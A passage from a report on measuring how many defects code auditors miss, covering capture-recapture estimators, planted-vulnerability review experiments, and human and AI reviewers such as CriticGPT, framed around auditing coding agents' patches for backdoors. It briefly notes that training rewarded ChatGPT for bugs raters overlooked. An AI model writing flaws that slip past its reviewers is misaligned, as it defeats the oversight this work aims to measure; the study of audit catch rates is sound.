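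*kD* − (*k* − 1)(*D* − *f*₁/*k*) = *D* + *f*₁(*k* − 1)/*k*

This is the first-order jackknife. Higher orders also consider what the team would lose without two or more of its members. The second-order version is

*D* + *f*₁(2*k* − 3)/*k* − *f*₂(*k* − 2)²/[*k*(*k* − 1)]

The statistician Anne Chao proposed a different estimator for Mh:

*D* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

If many defects turned up only once and few turned up twice, there are probably many more that nobody found. If *k* equally good reviewers find *f*₁ defects exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice, they will on average miss at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) × (*k* − 1)/*k* defects, however the defects differ in difficulty. Defects that no reviewer could find don't invalidate this minimum, because they only add to the number missed, but they can leave the true number far above it.

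Chao and colleagues' estimator for Mth begins with coverage, *C* = 1 − *f*₁/*T*, where *T* is the total length of all the reviewers' lists. If few finds are unique to one reviewer, coverage is high. The estimate is

*D*/*C* + (*f*₁/*C*) × γ²

where γ² measures how much the defects differ in difficulty. To calculate it, add up *i*(*i* − 1)*f*ᵢ over all values of *i*, multiply by *D*/*C*, divide by twice the sum of *n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ over all pairs of reviewers, and subtract one. A negative result counts as zero.

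Suppose four reviewers find 10 defects each, and their lists together contain 20 distinct defects. Eight of these are on only one list, six are on two, four are on three, and two are on all four.

| Estimator | Estimated defects | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|
| M0 and Mt, maximum likelihood | 22 | 2 |
| Mh, Chao | 25 | 5 |
| Mh, first-order jackknife | 26 | 6 |
| Mth, Chao | 27.5 | 7.5 |
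| Mh, second-order jackknife | 28 | 8 |

Estimates of how many defects the team missed range from two to eight, based on the same four lists. The estimates that allow for differences between defects are all higher, as expected if some defects are harder to find.

### Fitting a curve instead

Claes Wohlin and Per Runeson wanted a method that made fewer assumptions about reviewers and defects. Their detection profile method sorts the defects by how many reviewers found them, starting with the one that the most reviewers found, and plots those numbers as a falling curve. An analyst fits an exponential curve to the points,

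*m*ₓ = *A* × e^(−*bx*)

where *m*ₓ is the number of reviewers who found the defect in position *x*. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, so ordinary linear regression gives *A* and *b*. The estimated number of defects is the last position at which the curve is still at or above 0.5. In one example the curve is 5.155 × e^(−0.087*x*), which falls below 0.5 just after position 26, so the estimate is 26 defects.

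The method gives very inaccurate estimates if the curve has the wrong shape. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, describe an inspection in which five reviewers found 13 of 15 defects, each found by at least two of them. The fitted curve fell so slowly that it implied about 28 defects. The researchers tried a straight line whenever the counts didn't follow the order that an exponential curve implies. This removed some of the worst errors but still didn't beat the best capture-recapture models. A combined procedure, which used the curve when it fitted well and the jackknife when it didn't, worked better. With four or more reviewers, it was about as accurate as either method alone and avoided the extreme errors.

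### Tests on documents with known defects

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) was the first test on real software documents with known numbers of defects. It used the results of two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) extended the analysis. In the experiments, software professionals read requirements documents for a cash machine, a parking garage and two satellite ground systems. Each document appeared in both experiments with small changes, so the researchers treated the four as eight. Each of the eight had 15 to 29 defects, and six to eight people inspected it.

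The researchers formed every possible team of two from each document's inspectors, then every team of three, and so on. They calculated the estimates that each team's lists would have given and compared them with the known number of defects. With small teams, the typical estimate was far too low:

| Estimator | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| M0, maximum likelihood | −36% | −28% |
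| Mt, maximum likelihood | −45% | −34% |
| Mh, jackknife | −52% | −28% |

An error of −45% nearly doubles the apparent catch rate, so a reviewer who found 30% of the defects would seem to have found about 54%. 27 of the 139 pairs had no defect in common, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate was undefined for them.

Chao's estimators for Mh and Mth had smaller median errors but were occasionally far off. The worst estimate from a team of three was 15 times the true number of defects. The researchers concluded that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the models that let defects differ in difficulty had median errors of 5% to 16%. Allowing for differences between inspectors helped much less, perhaps because they were all experienced professionals. The 2001 evaluation recommends the jackknife because it was about as accurate as Chao's estimator for Mh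 and less prone to extreme errors.

These errors may well understate the problem. The "known" defects were ones that people had made and noticed while writing the documents, or had discovered later in development, so the researchers' true number couldn't include defects that nobody ever noticed. The tests therefore show how well the models estimate the number of defects that somebody eventually finds, but an auditor looking for backdoors also needs to know about the ones that nobody finds.

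Ahrefors and colleagues report that most evaluations in the first ten years recommended the jackknife, but that the field still lacked experience of using the estimates in practice. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* instead favours estimators based on coverage, which needed the fewest inspectors to become accurate. Inspectors' own guesses may also rival all of these formulas. The 2001 evaluation cites a study in which people estimated how much they had found with a median error of zero, although a median of zero can hide large errors in both directions.

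### Whether two inspectors are enough

Few companies will ask four people to read every patch. El-Emam and Laitenberger argued that estimates from two inspectors could still be useful because a team doesn't always need an accurate number. Suppose two inspectors have found 20 of 30 defects, and the company wants another inspection only if they have found less than 57%. An estimate of 24 total defects is 20% too low, but it still leads to the right decision because 20 is more than 57% of either total.

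A simulation covered 48 situations with 30 defects each, running each situation 1,000 times. The situations varied in the inspectors' abilities, the difficulty of the defects and the share that were hard. Chapman's estimator did best, because it always produces an estimate and works even if one inspector is much better than the other. It usually led to better decisions than never inspecting again, which was common practice at the time.

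The estimator failed badly when good inspectors faced many hard defects. In one situation, two highly capable inspectors reviewed a document with 10 easy defects and 20 hard ones. Together they found about 12 of the 30 on average, so the document needed another inspection. But about three-quarters of the defects they found were easy ones, so their lists overlapped heavily and the typical estimate was only 14 defects, which made it seem that they had found almost everything. With the 57% threshold, the estimate led to the right decision in only 1.9% of the runs.

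This situation should worry a company whose coding agents write patches. If agents fix the obvious defects before a human sees the patch, the remaining defects will tend to be hard to find. Two skilled auditors who agree about nearly every bad patch may just be finding the same easy ones. El-Emam and Laitenberger's looser standard, which only requires an estimate to fall on the correct side of a threshold, also doesn't help a company that needs an accurate catch rate.

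### Learning from past inspections

In their 2001 evaluation, Briand and colleagues tried to correct the estimates, which are usually too low, by scaling them up to offset the median error. For two inspectors and the jackknife, the median error was −52%, so the correction multiplied each estimate by about 2.1. This also multiplied the random errors, and the variance of the estimates rose by a factor of 3.7. When the correction was calculated from seven documents and applied to the eighth, estimates that had been much too low often stayed too low, and estimates that had been nearly right became too high.

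Other corrections use more of the information in past inspections. Wohlin and colleagues proposed sorting defects into classes before estimating, for example by separating those that only one reviewer found from the rest. Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, used past experience to improve this method and tested it on C programs. The improved method gave significantly better estimates than maximum likelihood, which was consistently too high, apparently because the inspectors had already found nearly every defect. A correction learned from the NASA documents would therefore have made the maximum likelihood estimates worse.

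Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* uses data from past inspections instead of a model of how reviewers find defects. For each past inspection, Padberg recorded roughly what share of the defects the team had found and how far apart its best and worst members were. For a new document, the method calculates what those two figures would be for each possible total number of defects, and favors the totals whose figures were common in past inspections. In one example, six reviewers each found between 20% and 43% of a document's 30 defects. The totals that best matched past inspections were 29 and anything from 33 to 38.

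On half of the NASA data, Padberg's estimates were off by an average of 6.6%. On the other half, the method flagged its estimates as too unreliable to use. That is better than giving a wrong estimate without warning, but it leaves a team without the catch rate it needs. These methods also need data from past inspections where the total number of defects is known. A company that has just started using coding agents has no such data, and if it counts the defects that eventually surface, it will miss the best-hidden ones.

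### A human and an AI as the two reviewers

An AI reviewer is much cheaper than a second human, so a company could afford to have one read every patch. How well the overlap between its finds and a human auditor's would estimate the number of missed defects depends on how often the two miss the same ones. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence by comparing the bugs that coding agents find with those that a software project's maintainers fix.

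The researchers copied 20 GitHub projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had agents running ten AI models search the copies for bugs. The best run found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. A panel of AI judges confirmed that 84% of a sample of the agents' other findings were real bugs, and a human who graded some of the same findings usually agreed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a kind of input it was supposed to support.

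The agents agreed with each other much more than with the maintainers. The researchers ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ten times at the same setting. On average, a second run repeated 57% of the first run's findings, but a run found only 7.6% of the bugs the maintainers found. Capture-recapture would therefore estimate Luna's catch rate at 57% if the second reviewer were another run of Luna, and at 7.6% if the second reviewer were the maintainers.

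The estimated totals differ just as much. Luna reported 2,774 findings per run, so two runs imply about 2,774 / 0.57 = 4,900 bugs in the 20 projects. That is almost certainly too low, because one run of a stronger model reported 8,285 findings. Across models, judges confirmed about 85% of the findings they examined. If 85% of Luna's findings are also real, pairing Luna with the maintainers implies about 31,000 bugs, though the true number is unknown.

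Two AI reviewers are therefore a poor choice, even if they come from different companies. Other models found a maintainers' bug 5% of the time when none of nine Luna runs had found it, and 87% of the time when all nine had. Bugs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the rest, so two models' lists will overlap too much, and both models will seem to find a larger share of the bugs than they do. The same problem could arise between an AI reviewer and the agent that wrote the patch, since the agent may already have removed the defects that an AI finds easily.

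A human and an AI seem less likely to share blind spots, but that doesn't make them independent. If they look for different things, the overlap will be too small and the human's catch rate will appear too low. Sorting the defects by type wouldn't solve this, because even within a single type of bug, Luna's runs typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Some bugs may also be hard for both to find. Maintainers' fixes more often involved bugs that appear only in a particular environment or when someone looks at the program's output than the agents' findings did, and a human auditor who only reads the patch could easily miss those too. That would make the human's catch rate appear too high, and the two lists wouldn't be enough to tell which effect was larger.

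PROBE also can't settle how human auditors compare with AI, because maintainers aren't auditors. Maintainers learn about bugs by running the software and from users' complaints, and they may know about many bugs that they never fix. A direct test would have human auditors and AI reviewers independently examine the same patches, some with known defects. The humans would have to finish before seeing the AI's comments, whereas many teams that use AI review show humans the comments first.

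Even when two reviewers' catches aren't independent, the defects the second reviewer finds set an upper limit on the first one's catch rate, just as defects discovered after merging do. A and B found 25 defects between them, and A found 20 of those, so A's catch rate is at most 80%. An AI reviewer can lower that limit cheaply if a person confirms its findings. Running it several times also helps. One run of the model Muse Spark found 15.9% of the maintainers' bugs on average, while five runs together found 26.7%.

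## Security reviews with known vulnerabilities: how much reviewers miss

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do harm. Code that contains one may compile, pass its tests and do everything its users want, so a reviewer who checks only that a patch works has no reason to reject it. Several research groups have given developers code containing vulnerabilities known to the researchers, and counted how many the developers reported. These experiments measure catch rates directly, without the assumptions needed to estimate unseen defects from the overlap between reviewers' findings. Catch rates for individual flaws range from 3% to 81%, depending on the flaw and on what the reviewers thought they were looking for.

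### Thirty developers and seven vulnerabilities

In a 2013 study, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. In cross-site request forgery, an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request the user never intended, such as a payment.

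None of the 30 developers found all seven flaws, but this sets only a loose limit on the catch rate. By the rule of three, the chance that such a developer finds all seven is probably below 3/30, or 10%. If the flaws were equally hard and a developer found each independently with probability *p*, the chance of finding all seven would be *p*⁷, which is below 10% whenever *p* is below about 72%. But if six flaws were obvious and the seventh undetectable, every developer would have found six of the seven, or 86%, and none would have found them all. Adding reviewers would help in the first case but not in the second.

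According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), Edmundson and colleagues concluded that manual review could be impractical because it takes several reviewers to find a vulnerability.

More experienced developers weren't reliably better. Thompson (2017), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, notes that experience had no statistically significant effect. But with only 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience.

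Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones (correlation 0.39). Some of their apparent skill may therefore have been a readiness to report anything suspicious. A test containing only bad patches would reward that readiness, because it has no sound patches for an auditor to reject by mistake.

### One planted flaw in a vacation system

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, planted a single vulnerability in the code each participant reviewed. Their online experiment had 146 participants, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience. The researchers told participants only that the study was about improving code review. Participants then reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines that let a company manage its employees' vacations.

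Eighty participants were randomly assigned a version with an SQL injection vulnerability. The code pasted an employee's ID directly into a database query, so anyone who entered a specially written ID could change what the query did. The other 66 got a version that didn't check the number of vacation days an employee was buying, so an employee who entered a negative number would receive money instead of paying it. Both flaws come from trusting user input, are easy to fix, and could be found from the code on the screen alone.

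Of the 80 participants, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection. Only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the unchecked quantity. The 95% Wilson intervals are 54% to 75% and 13% to 33%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers attribute it to familiarity. Many developers recognise the textbook SQL injection attack on sight, but a reviewer has to work out what a negative number of vacation days would do.

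The paper describes the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of being found were 52 to 28 for the SQL injection and 14 to 52 for the quantity, a ratio of 6.9. Reviewers found the SQL injection 65% of the time and the quantity 21% of the time, so the SQL injection was only about three times as likely to be found.

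Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which the researchers added to check that participants were making an effort. Of the 146 participants, 76 found it, and they were not significantly more or less likely than the others to find the vulnerability. So about half of the participants had a good reason to reject the change even if they missed the vulnerability.

### What a warning did

The researchers then explained what a vulnerability is, asked participants about their security habits, and told them that the change they had just read contained a vulnerability, without naming its type. Anyone who had missed it could look again.

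On the second attempt, 13 of the 28 participants who had missed the SQL injection found it, and 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity found that flaw. The other 60 still missed theirs. Counting both attempts, participants caught the SQL injection 81% of the time and the unchecked quantity 32%.

Participants seem to have missed the SQL injection for two reasons. Those who found it on the second attempt mostly said they had needed a reminder to think about security. They had the knowledge but had been checking other things, such as programming style. Those who missed it both times most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience, which a reminder can't fix. Several participants missed the unchecked quantity because they mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability and stopped looking.

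The experiment had no group that reread the code without a warning, so some of the 20 extra finds may have come from the second look alone. No participant found the ordinary bug on that second look, which suggests that rereading alone did little, but by then they were searching for something else. The warning also gave them more help than a real auditor gets. They knew that about 140 lines of code contained a vulnerability, and two-thirds of those whose code had the unchecked quantity still failed to find it.

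### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

A company can ask its auditors to look for security problems in every patch, even though it can't warn them about flaws it doesn't know of. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this helps by asking 150 participants to review a 160-line Java change that handled registration for a web service and had two planted vulnerabilities. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

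The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group got no special instructions. Another got a definition of a vulnerability and was asked to focus on security. The other two were also asked to focus on security, and each got a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, two of which pointed to the planted flaws, and the other had only the seven questions relevant to this change. The table shows how many people in each group found each flaw, based on the counts that Braz and colleagues report.

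| Instructions | Password in the log | MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Focus on security, 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Focus on security, 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about three times as likely to find at least one of the flaws. Eight of the 33 participants without instructions did so (24%), compared with 84 of the 117 in the other three groups (72%). The paper's summary says that the request increased the probability of detection eight times, which is impossible, since eight times even the 21% for MD5 would be well over 100%. As in the earlier experiment, the figure is an odds ratio. The odds were 8 to 25 without instructions and 84 to 33 in the other groups, which differ by a factor of 8.0.

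The checklists didn't produce a significant further improvement. This is surprising for the shorter one, which nearly showed participants where to look. Some participants read the checklist only after reviewing the code, or not at all. Others lacked the knowledge to use it. One participant considered the choice of MD5 during the review and judged it a good one. Because the groups were small, the difference between 61% and 68% for MD5 has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so the short checklist might have helped a lot with that flaw or done some harm.

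Other evidence also suggests that reviewers tend not to think about security unless asked. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) asked freelance developers to review password-storage code and prompted half of them to consider security. The freelancers said they felt responsible for security, yet almost half wanted to release insecure code. Prompting significantly increased their awareness of the problem. Outside experiments, di Biase and colleagues found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, addressed security, as *SeRe* (2026) notes.

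If a company plants bad patches and announces a security exercise, it will measure how well its auditors do when they are thinking about security. In the 2022 experiment, participants with security instructions caught the MD5 problem about three times as often as those without. They caught the password in the log about 15 times as often, although that figure depends on a single find in the group without security instructions. To measure how often its auditors catch bad patches on an ordinary day, the company has to give them their usual instructions.

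It could also change the ordinary instructions, which takes very little effort. It is less clear whether the benefit would last, because the participants reviewed only one change, shortly after reading the request. An auditor who sees the same sentence above every patch for a year may stop noticing it. The request might also lead auditors to reject more sound patches. Neither experiment by Braz and colleagues can rule this out, because every participant reviewed a vulnerable change. Using only bad patches may also have inflated the catch rates, since people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

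### Differences between flaws and between reviewers

Without prompting, participants in the two experiments caught the four planted vulnerabilities 65%, 21%, 21% and 3% of the time. The average is 28%, but this is a very imprecise estimate for vulnerabilities in general. If each flaw counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the average runs from zero to about 70%. Recruiting thousands more participants would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only four flaws.

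Even the 65% for SQL injection may be too high for everyday work. *SeRe* also describes research by Yu and colleagues on security defects in code review, in which reviewers frequently flagged resource leaks and timing errors between parallel processes but often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The experiments' participants were also volunteers who had finished the whole task. Of the 472 people who opened the 2021 experiment, only 146 provided usable results. But Braz and colleagues point out that people may pay more attention to their own projects, where more is at stake.

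The reviewers differed as well. In the 2022 experiment, 54 of the 117 participants with security instructions found the password in the log and 73 found the use of MD5. Since 84 found at least one flaw, 54 + 73 − 84 = 43 must have found both. If the two findings were independent, about 34 would have found both. Participants who found one flaw were therefore more likely to find the other (correlation 0.33).

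This gives a rough value of 0.33 for ρ, the correlation between results from the same auditor. At that value, the 40 results from four auditors in the earlier example would carry about as much information as 10 independent ones, compared with 14 at a ρ of 0.2. But the estimate comes from two flaws and from strangers recruited online, who probably differ more than auditors in one company. The study's own statistical model also showed little or no variation between reviewers, so ρ could be lower.

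The experiments offer little help in picking better reviewers from their CVs. In the 2021 experiment, years of professional experience made no significant difference. People who reviewed code often, or who thought about vulnerabilities while writing code, were more likely to find the flaw. The 2022 experiment did not confirm the benefit of frequent reviewing, and thinking about vulnerabilities while coding significantly helped only with finding the password in the log. When researchers test about 20 characteristics at once, one will usually look significant by chance. An auditor's results on planted patches are probably a better guide to ability than a job title.

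A patch with several defects can count as caught even when the reviewer has found only one of them. Of the participants with security instructions, 72% (84 people) found at least one vulnerability, but only 43 of them found both; the other 41 found one. If the patch's author fixed that one and the next audit covered only the fix, the other vulnerability would be merged.

### What a second reviewer adds

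If one auditor misses too much, a company can have several people audit each patch and reject it if any of them finds the defect. When each auditor has a catch rate of *p* and the auditors' misses are independent, the chance that all *k* of them miss is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one catches the defect is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each auditor catches 50% of bad patches, two auditors together miss 25% and four miss about 6%. Adding auditors also increases false alarms: if each wrongly rejects 2% of sound patches, two together wrongly reject about 4%.

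The formula is too optimistic when some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose each auditor has a 90% chance of catching any easy defect and a 10% chance of catching any hard one, and half of the defects are easy. The average catch rate is 50%. But two auditors both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the easy defects and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the hard ones, for an average of 41%.

| Auditors per patch | Missed if auditors catch every defect 50% of the time | Missed if they catch half 90% of the time and half 10% |
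|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 4 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |

The extra auditors find so few more defects because 90% of those the first auditor misses are hard to find. The second auditor catches 10% of these hard defects and 90% of the remaining easy ones, which is only 18% of all the defects left. To bring the share of missed defects below 5%, a company would need five auditors per patch if all defects were equally easy to find, but 22 with this mixture of easy and hard defects.

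For two auditors there is an exact expression. Let *a* and *b* be their average catch rates, and *c* the covariance between their chances of finding each defect, as in the Lincoln-Petersen calculation. The share of defects that both miss is

(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *c*

If each defect is equally easy for both auditors, *c* is the variance of the catch rate across defects. In the example, each defect's catch rate is 0.4 above or below the average, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16, and 0.25 + 0.16 gives the 41%. To calculate this, a company needs to know how the catch rate varies between defects as well as its average, which means testing several auditors on each of many planted patches.

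Two auditors with opposite strengths do better than the simple formula predicts. If each catches 90% of the defects that the other catches 10% of the time, *c* is −0.16 and together they miss 9%. This is a reason to pair a security specialist with someone who knows the product well, or to ask the second auditor to look for different problems.

Differences between auditors do not cause the same difficulty, provided that a company assigns them at random and they work separately. For any single defect, the chance that two randomly chosen auditors both miss it is simply the square of the average miss rate for that defect. This makes it possible to estimate from the 2022 experiment what a second reviewer would have added:

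| Flaw | One reviewer, no instructions | Two reviewers, no instructions | One reviewer with security instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the log | 3% | 6% | 46% |
| MD5 | 21% | 38% | 62% |

For both flaws, asking the first reviewer to think about security would have helped much more than adding a second reviewer without instructions. It would have taken about four uninstructed reviewers to match one instructed reviewer on MD5, and about 20 on the password in the log. The figure of 20 is very uncertain because only one uninstructed reviewer caught the logged password, a rate of 3%. The 95% interval for that rate extends to 15%, but even at 15% it would take about four uninstructed reviewers.

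All of this assumes that the auditors work separately. If the second auditor can see that a colleague has already approved the patch, they may check it less carefully. Two people who each expect the other to check a patch's security could even catch less together than one person who knows that nobody else will look.

### One, two and four reviewers at Lucent

Few studies have randomly varied the number of reviewers in real work. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) did so at Lucent Technologies. Over 18 months, the researchers ran 88 inspections of new code for a compiler that a Lucent team was writing for developers of a telephone switching system. For each inspection, they randomly chose a team size of one, two or four reviewers and drew the reviewers at random from 11 experienced developers. Each reviewer read the code alone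 before meeting the author and any other reviewers on the team to go through the findings.

Some pieces of code went to two separate teams, which let the researchers compare, for example, a pair of people who met and a pair who never did.

The researchers couldn't calculate a catch rate because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. They instead measured defects found per thousand lines, assuming that random assignment would spread defects evenly across the different team sizes. The median across all inspections was 12. They counted as defects only problems that would have made the program run inefficiently or fail to meet its requirements or design. These made up 18% of the issues recorded at the meetings. Another 60% concerned style and readability, and 22% required no change.

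Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Two people who inspected the code separately did as well as two who met, and two separate pairs did as well as a team of four. A second reviewer therefore helped even without discussion, which is encouraging for audits in which people work alone.

The mixture of easy and hard defects doesn't fit the details of this pattern, although it would produce a similar one. If reviewers had kept finding the same easy defects, their lists would have overlapped heavily. In the example with catch rates of 90% and 10%, about 70% of the defects that two auditors find between them are on both lists. At Lucent the median overlap was zero, which is partly why the researchers abandoned capture-recapture. Reviewers in teams of four also each found as many defects while reading alone as reviewers in teams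 of two. With so little overlap, four people should have brought almost twice as many defects to the meeting as two did.

Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger teams lost some of this advantage in the meeting. Teams of four dismissed a larger share of the issues their members had raised, and some of those may have been real defects. Teams found 30% of their defects during the meeting, and larger teams found no more there than smaller ones. If Porter and colleagues are right, a company that uses several auditors should let any one of them stop a patch, at least until somebody has checked the complaint, instead of asking the group to agree.

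Chance could also explain much of the result. Only 46 inspections used a single team: seven with one reviewer, 26 with two and 13 with four. A typical piece of code had about 300 lines, so an inspection found only three or four defects, and the number varied widely. An experiment of this size could miss a real difference between two reviewers and four. Zero overlap is also less surprising when each inspection finds so few defects.

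The result for single reviewers is uncertain for a different reason. The researchers had promised the developers that they would drop any arrangement that put the product at risk, and they stopped using single reviewers early in 1995 because those inspections found too little. Stopping after seven poor results can make an arrangement look worse than it is. But most inspections in the first few months found more defects than later ones, perhaps because developers tested later code more thoroughly before inspection. Single reviewers worked only in the earlier part of the project and still found less, so adding a second reviewer may have helped even more than the comparison suggests.

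Studies of existing projects disagree about whether more reviewers help with security. *SeRe* describes Thompson and Wagner's analysis of 3,126 open-source projects, which found that projects with more thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities but that the number of reviewers had little impact. Braz and colleagues cite other studies that associated more reviewers with more secure software, as well as research on Chromium that contradicts those findings. Without random assignment, such studies can't easily separate the effect of extra reviewers from the reasons for adding them. A change to the way a browser stores passwords probably gets more reviewers than a change to its help pages, and is also more likely to contain a vulnerability, however well they review it.

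## Planted bugs in AI-written code, and reviewers who have AI help

The reviewers at Lucent and in the security experiments worked without AI. An auditor today may read a patch that a coding agent wrote, with an AI reviewer's comments alongside it. Both could change how many bugs the auditor misses. OpenAI studied both in 2024, using planted bugs, while developing an AI model called CriticGPT.

### How OpenAI planted and scored bugs

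OpenAI paid contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers and used the ratings to train it. Whenever a contractor overlooked a bug, the training rewarded ChatGPT for writing it. OpenAI therefore trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code so that contractors would notice more bugs. To measure how many they noticed, OpenAI needed code with known bugs.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI had contractors plant bugs in AI-written code. A contractor took a real ChatGPT answer that was mostly Python code, added a subtle bug, and explained the bug as if reporting it in a code review. In one example, a function should make several separate empty lists, but the contractor changed it to make one list and refer to it several times. The function still runs and its output looks right, but adding an item to one of the lists now adds it to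 all of them.

A second contractor reviewed the altered code without seeing the explanation of the bug. Raters then compared four reviews of the same code, without knowing which came from people and which from AI. They used the explanation as an answer key and scored each review from 1 (definitely missed the bug) to 7 (definitely included it).

Nobody scored their own review in this evaluation. This was sensible because contractors who rated their own work while OpenAI was collecting training data gave it higher scores than independent raters did. Having a known bug to check for makes it possible to score reviews, and it also makes the scores more reliable. Raters agreed with each other more about whether a review included the known bug than about the review's other qualities, such as completeness.

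The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, look things up and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of them. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

The human reviewers still missed most of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues report the catch rates only in a bar chart, which shows the reviewers catching roughly a quarter of the bugs and CriticGPT more than three-quarters. Ordinary ChatGPT, without the special training, also caught far more than the reviewers did.

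McAleese and colleagues suggest three reasons for the low human detection rate. The most important was that people working alone made fewer comments, despite the time they spent. They also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were simply hard. The researchers add that some people could surely have beaten the models. The contractors were representative of the people OpenAI used, so they were the right group for measuring its process, but another company's engineers might do much better on code they know well.

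The results are also old. OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical deployment. OpenAI's newer code reviewer can look through a whole repository and run the code, whereas CriticGPT saw only a short answer.

### Why the inserted bugs were hard to spot

OpenAI also used a second set of bugs, which ChatGPT had produced on its own and a contractor had already detected. These were more natural than the inserted bugs, but people found them easier to spot, and they were less severe on average.

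One reason is that somebody had already spotted them. If reviewers catch half of all bugs 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, as in the earlier example, 90% of the bugs that a first reviewer catches are easy ones. A second reviewer will therefore catch 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, although the average catch rate is only 50%. In general, if *p* is the average catch rate and *v* is the variance of the catch rate between bugs, then

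catch rate on bugs that somebody has already caught = *p* + *v*/*p*

In the example *v* is 0.16, and 0.5 + 0.16/0.5 gives the 82%. A company that tests its auditors on defects from its own review records will get an inflated figure for the same reason. The more its defects vary in difficulty, the more inflated the figure will be.

The way contractors made the inserted bugs had the opposite effect. They had access to an AI critic, and OpenAI asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability *q* on each attempt, independently, the bug passes this check with probability 1 − *q*³. A bug that the critic catches half the time has an 88% chance of passing, while one that it catches 95% of the time has only a 14% chance. The check therefore mainly removed bugs that the critic would catch almost every time. OpenAI didn't enforce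 it strictly, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for the research team and for AI.

Planted defects that an AI inspected and missed may be more realistic than unchecked ones, because coding agents may also remove the obvious bugs from real patches.

Planted bugs could also be too easy to find if they leave traces of editing. To check, OpenAI trained other models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did better, so the bugs at least had no trivial giveaway. A company could run the same test on its planted patches before using them. If a simple program can pick them out, an auditor may learn to as well.

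Neither set represents the bugs that ChatGPT writes and nobody notices. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs differ considerably from natural ones, so anyone applying the human catch rate of roughly a quarter to ordinary AI-written code would first need to adjust it for the mix of defects.

### What people added to the critic's work

In another part of the study, contractors started from a draft review that CriticGPT had written. They often deleted its comments or kept them unchanged, but less often added their own.

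OpenAI tested these joint reviews on bugs that people had already detected. Contractors who had CriticGPT's draft covered all the serious problems much more often than contractors working alone, but no more often than CriticGPT alone. They made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT but more than unassisted contractors. In effect, they filtered CriticGPT's findings and did little further searching.

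Raters preferred the joint reviews to unassisted human ones about 60% of the time, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no preference. This figure doesn't measure the share of bugs caught, since raters also considered clarity, brevity and false complaints. They preferred CriticGPT's reviews alone to unassisted human ones about as often, at 63%.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also acknowledges that the drafts sometimes misled contractors, who made mistakes after reading about bugs the AI had invented. In another test, people had 20 minutes to choose the correct one of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, without running the code. An early critic didn't significantly help people do this, because it usually couldn't spot the bugs.

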